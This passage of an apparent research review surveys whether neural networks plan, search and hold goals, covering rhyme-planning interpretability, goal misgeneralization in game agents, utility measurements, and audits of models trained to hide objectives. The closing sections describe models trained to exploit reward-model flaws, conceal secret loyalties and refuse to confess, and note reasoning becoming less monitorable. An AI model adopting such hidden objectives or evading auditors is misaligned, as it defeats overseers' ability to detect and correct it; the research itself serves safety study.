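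Leela can also estimate the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance to the position after the winning move than to the one after the move it had chosen. So within a single forward pass, Leela does not reliably pick the move that leads to the position it rates highest. It seems closer to the hybrid that Millidge expected, in which look-ahead generates candidate moves and learned habits affect which one the network plays.

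This makes it harder to predict behaviour even from a correctly identified mechanism. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are forced mates in two moves. Someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would expect it to play these checkmates, and would be wrong in roughly 2,000 positions. Retargeting has the same weakness, because an engineer could redirect the look-ahead and the last layer could still suppress the moves it found.

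## Whether language models plan before they write

A language model writes one token at a time, yet it can end the second line of a couplet on a rhyme, which seems to require planning the ending in advance. The model can write out a plan first, as assistants often do in the reasoning they produce before an answer, and people can read that plan. A model might also form a plan in its activations without writing it down.

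A language model can form a plan in one forward pass and use it in later ones without writing it down, because its attention layers can read activations from every earlier position whenever it computes a new token. A plan formed at the end of one line of a poem could therefore influence every word of the next. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this *latent planning* and set two conditions for it. *Forward planning* requires that an internal representation of a later word cause the model to write that word, and *backward planning* requires that the same representation also cause the model to write a context in which the word fits.

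Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas", and later writes "Austin" because of that representation. This meets the first condition but not the second, because the model could have predicted the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital. Hanna and Ameisen also argue that a successful probe isn't enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning.

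### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The researchers used a *transcoder*, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a *feature*, ideally corresponds to one property of the text. People label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. A transcoder only approximates the model, so the researchers used it to form a hypothesis, then tested that hypothesis by changing the features in the model itself.

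Haiku did much of the work at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then affected the middle of the line as well as its end. They activated features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a", and so helped produce a line in which a rabbit made sense.

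When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to suit it. They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at different positions, but this changed the last word only when they added it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. For example, one poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and its second line originally ended with "night". With "green" added, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

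This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and on a very small scale it resembles the replaceable target that Wentworth expects to find. When the researchers replaced one part of Haiku's internal state, the model wrote competently towards a different word. It did so even though the couplet needed a rhyme for "light", and neither "green" nor "rabbit" is one. Whatever picks the word therefore seems to be separate from whatever builds the line around it.

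The evidence for search is weaker. Two candidate words were active at once and Haiku used one, but the experiments don't show that it compared the lines it could write with each. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan.

### Planning and model size

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment on Haiku, because its weights are private. Hanna and Ameisen therefore studied five models that anyone can download, all from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family and with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights.

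The first task tested planning one word ahead. A model given "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and it has a basis for choosing "an" only if it has already selected a word that starts with a vowel sound. In a second task, the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before stating how many dogs remain when 4 out of 5 have left. A third task used the Spanish articles "el" and "la", with less success.

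When "a" was the right article, every model chose it more than 80% of the time, but "a" is so common that they could do this without planning. When "an" was right, the two smallest models always wrote "a". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time. On the question about dogs, some of the smaller models worked out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

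Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the preceding article. These activated other features that made "an" more likely. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. This worked even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they contain a weak form of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", so the plan seems to matter mainly when the model has to write "an" instead of the more common "a".

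When the researchers repeated the changes while holding all the model's other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the feature for "accountant" does not act mainly by raising the probability of "an" directly, as it might if the model had only learned that the two words often occur together. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that can hardly explain how it chooses "is" in "there is 1 dog left". Some doubt remains because artificially adding a planning feature often made the models write the planned word but seldom made them write an article before it.

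The researchers used rhyming couplets to test planning over a longer distance. A larger Qwen model wrote 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and the five models completed the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as rhymes. It mostly did so without planning the rhyming word at the line break. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it began the next line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and directed its attention back to "stayed". This carried the rhyme sound forward, and the line ended with "laid".

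Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so these features do control a later word. The words in the middle of the second line changed too. If the model had chosen them to prepare for the new rhyme, the new line should have been easier to finish with that rhyme than the old one. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both versions and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so there was no good evidence of backward planning.

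The largest models showed a little more planning over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active shortly before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers used features like this to steer the models on 100 story openings, the models sometimes built a phrase around the chosen word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely produced coherent text adapted to the word.

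Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these abilities are piecemeal. The circuit for choosing "an" differs from the circuit for finishing a couplet, and they found no mechanism that serves all kinds of planning. They suggest that a model learns to plan for one task at a time, starting where planning reduces its training error most, and that a small model may lack the capacity to learn the rest. This fits the view that networks are collections of learned rules much better than the view that they run a general-purpose search.

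It may be weaker evidence about today's strongest models, which are much bigger and are also trained with reinforcement learning. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts each word of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it is still given "an" before predicting the next word, and "accountant" is then easy, so poor planning adds little to its error. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and Hanna and Ameisen think this could favor planning more strongly.

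### Information that is present but unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the model's activations. In the largest model of each family, the probes were much more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size, for example from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-weight Gemma-3 model to 38 in the 27-billion-weight one.

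On ordinary prose, a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so models don't carry this kind of information about every text. By the usual standard of probing, then, all three large models appeared to plan their rhymes at the line break.

Activation patching produced a different result. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme, then let the model write the second line. Gemma-3-27B used the other poem's rhyme in 63% of samples when they patched layer 33. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, whichever layer they patched. Ma and Rui could change these two models' rhymes only by patching the last word of the first line. Both models have information about the rhyme at the line break but don't appear to use it there. Ma and Rui suggest the information is there simply because the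 line break attends strongly to the word before it and so picks up information about that word.

In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word changes the rhyme in early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads, three of which devote at least 95% of their attention at the line break to the rhyming word. Patching one, two or three of the heads did almost nothing, so testing them only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. Patching all five, in a version of the experiment that isolated this route, changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

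The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%, but the handoff appeared consistently. It's less clear whether this is planning. The first line already fixes the rhyme sound, so Gemma could just be moving "rhymes with *fright*" to a position where it's easier to use. Unlike the experiment on Haiku, this one didn't test whether the model represented a particular word in advance or fit the rest of the line to it.

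The choice of tool can also hide a mechanism. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to change the rhymes of Gemma 2 2B with six common methods, including steering and activation patching, and none worked. (Jacopin uses *prolepsis* to mean a network's early decision that no later layer corrects.) Steering did work on a factual question, where it changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%. On each of 20 groups of rhymes, its probability of changing the rhyme was below 0.5%.

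Jacopin then used a transcoder. In one prompt, a line ended with "about" and the next began "And found a hidden passage". Suppressing the features for words like "about" and adding the feature for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%. A researcher who stopped after the first six methods might have concluded that the model had no such mechanism.

This is not good evidence of planning. The change worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, so it affected only the model's next choice. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, planning requires a representation that influences a word further ahead. Jacopin first presented the result as a replication of Anthropic's finding, but a correction in July 2026 states that the line break has no causal effect in these small models. It also limits the claim about failed methods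 to the six that Jacopin tried, because other researchers had shifted rhymes by steering.

Jacopin also compared Gemma with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, using the logit lens to see which words each layer favoured. In Gemma, rhyming words appeared at layer 14 and lasted to the final layer. In Llama, which has only 16 layers, they appeared around layers 11 to 14 and then faded, much as Leela found some winning moves and then dropped them. Jacopin suggests that a network needs more than 16 layers to maintain such a decision, but comparing two models can't establish this.

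### Searching a graph

Choosing a rhyme involves a few candidates and one main constraint, but finding a route or a proof can take a long series of choices, many of which lead nowhere. Researchers study this kind of search with *directed graphs*, which are sets of points joined by one-way arrows. The prompt lists the arrows and names a starting point and a target, and the model has to output where to go.

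In 2024, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues reported that transformers struggle to learn to search. They trained small transformers on practically unlimited examples, and the networks learned to search small graphs when the examples were chosen well. For every point in the graph, each network stored a record of the points reachable from it, and each layer extended these records. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and neither adding weights nor letting the networks write out their steps solved the problem.

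A theorem in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) makes the limits look less severe, at least in principle. It concerns depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches the target or a dead end, then goes back to the last point with an unexplored arrow. The model writes down each point it visits, so the text records where the search has been, and each forward pass only has to choose the next step.

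A two-layer transformer needs far less width to do this than a one-layer transformer. For a graph of N points, the required width (attention heads × vector length × bits per number) grows roughly as N log N with two layers and at least as fast as N² with one. Ignoring constant factors, a graph of 1,000 points requires about 10,000 with two layers and a million with one.

Further layers let the model look ahead before it chooses. Ma and Sojoudi describe a transformer with k layers, for any k of at least 3, that can check whether a choice leads to the target within

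1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Five layers can look 5 steps ahead and ten layers 129. The number grows this fast because each added layer doubles the distance covered. Suppose the arrows run A → B → C → D → E, and each point's activations already record the points one step away. In the next layer, A reads B's record and learns about C, while C reads D's and learns about E. One layer later, A reads C's record, which now covers both D and E, so A's own record reaches four steps.

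This weakens the argument that a fixed number of layers permits only shallow look-ahead, because a search that doubles its reach with each layer can look much further ahead than one that advances a single step per layer. But the doubling method needs every point of the graph to have its own place in the prompt, where the network can store a record. A chess position doesn't come with a list of the positions that could follow it, so a network would have to construct those positions before it could connect them.

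The formula also describes a network that Ma and Sojoudi designed, so it shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Their theorem about learning covers only two-layer transformers, which don't have this long look-ahead. It assumes that the training data are carefully selected written records of depth-first search, in which no label for a point has a special role, and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. They prove that, under those conditions, the network learns a search that also works on new graphs. Ordinary text contains few complete records of searches, so the theorem is compatible with Saparov's finding that learning to search is hard. It doesn't settle whether language models learn anything similar.

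### Learning from examples as a kind of optimization

Given a prompt such as "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →", a language model can infer the rule and answer "6" without changing its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues claimed that transformers can do this by running gradient descent inside the forward pass, with the examples in the prompt as training data. They called such transformers mesa-optimizers.

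The mathematics is simple for a rule of the form y = wx. To fit examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, gradient descent starts with w = 0 and repeatedly adds

η × [(y₁ − wx₁)x₁ + (y₂ − wx₂)x₂ + …]

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each step. After the first step, the prediction for a new input x is

η × [y₁(x₁x) + y₂(x₂x) + …]

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this. It compares the new input with each earlier input, weights the earlier answers by the results, and adds them up. Each further layer can carry out another step. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and η = 0.1, w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. The prediction for an input of 3 goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6. Small transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on problems of this type behaved very much like this construction.

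Real language models may work differently. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi objected that the experiments had trained networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models pick up this ability from ordinary text. They also found that the order of the examples affected a Llama model's in-context learning differently than it affected gradient descent.

Even if language models run gradient descent, critics deny that this amounts to pursuing a goal. The search compares values of w by how closely they fit the examples, and no part of it compares actions or their effects on the world. A system with the goal of low error might try to get the user to supply easier examples, but this mechanism only fits the examples it is given. An engineer who found it could make it fit other data, but couldn't make it pursue an outcome in the world.

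The network in the construction applies the update that would reduce its error without calculating that error as a single score. Whether it is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends, as with the Sokoban network, on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". Its answers wouldn't show whether it is one either, because a network could reach the same answer without gradual improvement by dividing x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ by x₁² + x₂², which gives 10/5 = 2 in one step.

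### Solving problems without writing the steps

A model can also work through several steps inside a single forward pass. The researchers who studied Haiku's rhymes gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku immediately answered "Austin", and features for Texas became active along the way. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although a more direct, possibly memorised, association between Dallas and Austin was active as well.

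Haiku can hold intermediate results in arithmetic too. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features that add 4 and 5 push the model towards writing "9". Other features detect that a multiplication follows and let the model use the 9 in the next step to write "27".

A model's description of its own method can be wrong. Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its features showed that one set of computations had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

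Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at working out answers without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team cites this trend as one reason it is working on tools that monitor activations directly.

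A higher score without written reasoning doesn't show how the model got its answers. The model may have stored more facts, learned better rules, or become able to carry out more steps in a row, and only some of these methods would involve search. To tell them apart, researchers need to see the intermediate steps. They can already recover some of these steps with tools such as the Jacobian lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*). But a chain of steps such as Dallas, Texas, Austin contains no choice between alternatives. Evidence of search would have to include options that the model evaluated and rejected, like the dead ends in the Sokoban network's plans.

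## Whether goals can be found inside a network

The 2019 example of an agent that might head for red things instead of doors was hypothetical. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes trained agents that made this kind of mistake. One learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a series of mazes. In new mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to go by colour rather than shape.

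*Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. To distinguish this from confusion, Langosco and colleagues estimated the probability that an agent's path came from something heading for a particular square rather than from a device with no goal. In a small grid, this probability was 0.9999 for a path to where the goal used to be and 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck.

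Researchers have since looked inside such agents, and inside language models, for whatever determines the goals they pursue. The proposal to retarget a network's search suggests testing anything they find by changing it and checking whether the network's goal changes but its skill does not.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

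Success rates can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, a trained agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character can run into the coin by accident. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

"Move right" and "go to the wall" both describe this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The network also has a second output, the *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Someone who took these estimates for the agent's goal would have expected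 it to stop at the wall.

An engineer might not have been able to retarget this agent to the coin either. Retargeting requires the network to represent the new target, and Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Training does little to make an agent represent the coin if it can get every reward by moving right. Trinh and Nguyen wanted agents to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, but agents using methods that relied on their internal state asked only after they had already made mistakes.

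Changing the training data works much better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. This fix is easy, but it depends on someone noticing the ambiguity before training.

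Agents can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests. Opening a chest used up one key. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. This behavior doesn't require planning, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

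### Moving the cheese inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes, always putting it in or near the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks, which had 3.5 million weights. In about 5,000 mazes where the path forked between the cheese and the corner, the network went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

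The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracts the network more than cheese that is the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line. This fits shard theory, in which nearby cheese triggers one drive while another pulls towards the corner. Alex Turner, one of the researchers, helped propose that theory.

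About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels mostly carry the cheese's location but also a little other information.

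They then raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, which often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and averaged the probability of each correct step along the direct path to a chosen square. In small mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways they hadn't found. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

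Mini and colleagues call these channels retargetable goal representations. But editing them works much like moving the cheese, so it may change only the network's representation of where the cheese is, not its goal of reaching cheese. Changing the goal would mean making the network seek something else, such as a gem, and nobody has found a part of this network that can be edited to do this.

### Reflexes in a survival game

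A maze gives an agent little to pursue besides the cheese and the corner. Thomas Bush, who led one of the studies of planning in Sokoban, looked for goals in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush explains that a game with so many tasks seemed likely to encourage long-range reasoning that could serve different goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

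Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals well, but probes on the raw description of the game did just as well. The next sensible task is usually obvious from what the agent can see and is carrying, so the probes gave no evidence of a stored goal. Steering the agent along the directions the probes had learned also didn't make it pursue other goals.

Bush had more success by changing the weights. He retrained copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each on a single reward, such as one for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. He then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the agent's 5 million weights was enough for it to match the retrained copy. Other transplants made it craft torches or build bridges across water.

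The transplanted weights changed what the agent did, but probably not by redirecting a planner. Bush thinks they strengthen habits the agent already had, so that it more readily starts hunting cows when it sees one. Each goal also seemed to have its own weights, with no common set that an engineer could use to give the agent any chosen goal. Researchers found the 500 weights by training the agent further, so an investigator with only the original agent would not have known which ones to change.

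### A language model with a map

A language model acting as an agent receives its goal in the prompt, so researchers know what it should be pursuing. Arghal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids with walls and a goal square, and had it choose one step at a time. They wanted to know whether it made mistakes because it was pursuing a different goal or because it represented the grid inaccurately.

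The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it started reasoning. Small nonlinear networks identified about 70% of squares correctly, far more than linear probes. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but even on the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one.

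Many of the mistakes may therefore be sensible steps towards a goal whose position the model has slightly wrong. Some of the agreement must be chance, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, perhaps because the probes had to output a single square for a goal whose position the activations encoded only roughly.

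The activations also held some information about later moves. Before the model reasoned, a decoder could predict its first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After reasoning, the next move became easier to predict (66.5%, up from 41.5%), but the map became harder to recover.

Patching, which here meant replacing activations with those from a grid with a different goal square, was less informative. It changed the model's moves only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to rewriting the prompt, so it confirms that the model uses the grid but doesn't locate a separate place where the goal is stored.

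Something besides the prompt also influenced the model's moves. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and the useless key lay on one of them, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. The agent that hoarded keys had learned to do so from rewards, but both systems tended to collect an object that is usually useful.

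### Choices that fit a utility function

Another way to look for a language model's goals is to make it choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and required them to answer "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders, then looked for a set of scores, or *utilities*, that would account for each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistency. The model should then prefer x to y with probability

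Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

Such utility scores fitted the preferences of larger models better. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Linear probes could predict the utility scores from activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility score more than 60% of the time.

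Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But even a weak preference can produce a lopsided exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives rises with the logarithm of N. Suppose that saving ten times as many people adds 0.5 to the utility, and that the model rates saving Japanese lives 0.5 higher than saving the same number of American lives. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but if the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 69% of the time.

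Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared 11 countries in the same way but gave GPT-4o the option to answer "No preference". It chose that option in 100% of comparisons. When they removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared.

This shows that the ranking disappears as soon as the model can decline to rank, which fits poorly with Mazeika and colleagues' description of "deeply ingrained biases". It doesn't quite refute the original finding, though. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that a model might deny such preferences when asked outright, and a person who sincerely says that all lives are equal may still favor some lives when forced to choose.

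A model's measured values also depend on the wording and layout of the questions. Khan and colleagues asked five models survey questions and changed only the order of the answers, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the typical difference between the human populations of different countries. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained on varying mixtures of opinions. When the answers were listed in reverse order, the models' measured values usually moved in the opposite direction as the mixture changed. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which guards against a bias toward the first option but not against other effects of wording.

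### A stricter test of coherence

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should usually still prefer the first after it is improved. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test whether utilities carry over to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a ladder and comparison outcome if it chose each version at least as often as the worse ones.

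On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. Larger models did not consistently do better. The three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time without written reasoning, and 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% with it. Letting the smallest model reason in writing helped more than replacing it with the largest. Models were most coherent about saving lives and species and least coherent about personal freedom and religion, topics on which Ajayi and colleagues think the training text contains more disagreement.

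The pass rate makes models look less coherent than they are, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Each ladder has six steps, so a model with an independent 92% chance of going the right way at each step would pass only about 61% of the time. Most choices broadly followed the ladders, and when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

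The test can also be too easy to pass. A model passes if it chooses all seven versions equally often, and the curves for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate (80.1% with reasoning), were notably flat. The evidence fits a rough ranking that predicts most choices but is too inexact to rely on for a new choice.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a coherent ranking of outcomes is not a goal unless the model acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and told them that if their work was chosen as the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other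 language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which was within the margin of error of 50%. The models could have done better, since the text they wrote when simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of the time. They did respond to some consequences. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

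The models might not believe that the sponsor exists, or might not connect an essay with saving lives, so the result doesn't rule out preferences that matter elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman mention another 2026 study in which measured preferences predicted advice about donations and some refusals. But a person who badly wanted an outcome would usually work harder for it, and these models did not. Their rankings seem to reflect how the models answer questions about outcomes more than what they try to bring about.

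### Auditing a model that hides its objective

Asking a model about its preferences is of little use if it has learned not to reveal what it is pursuing. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an objective that the researchers had trained a language model to hide. They first trained the model on documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One flaw described in the documents was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

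The model then also exploited flaws that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting during training. This makes "objective" a better word than "habit". Putting chocolate in recipes and recommending bottled water have nothing in common except that both would supposedly please a reward model, and Bennett requires this kind of unity before explaining behaviour by a goal.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but we can't tell how much the weights contributed because the successful teams also had the training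 data.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent equipped with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent also uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, it used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model's behaviour.

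### When internal access helps

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model with different sets of tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

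With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not need access to the model's internals:

- having the model continue raw text, outside any conversation (58.0%)
- having it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's (53.2%)
- writing the beginning of its answer for it (51.6%)

In each case, a second language model produced many varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat.

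Tools that use activations helped mainly with the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced false signs of misbehaviour.

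But some gains were much larger than the averages. One tool, the *activation oracle*, is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. On some of the models that secretly opposed AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success rate from 0% to 88%. In another audit, the investigator learned what to ask about from a sparse autoencoder, in which features for AI governance and safety policy were active on unrelated prompts.

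Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. The investigator sometimes used the tool only five or ten times before going back to chatting, or failed to pick out the relevant features from a long list. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. The low scores therefore measure only what this investigator could do with internal access, and the activations may reveal more than it found.

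Another option, when an earlier version of the model exists, is to compare the two sets of weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts a model's original weights from its retrained ones and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. Tests on AuditBench suggest that an implanted behaviour is concentrated in that pattern. This may be partly because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted it by training small add-on sets of weights, which can change the model in only a limited number of directions. If a goal formed gradually during the original training, there would be no clear earlier version without it to subtract.

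### Goals that belong to a character

Two of the most successful auditing tools take the model out of its role as an assistant. Information that a model leaves out when it writes as the assistant may appear when it writes as the user. This makes sense if the secret belongs to the assistant, a character the model plays, rather than to the model as a whole.

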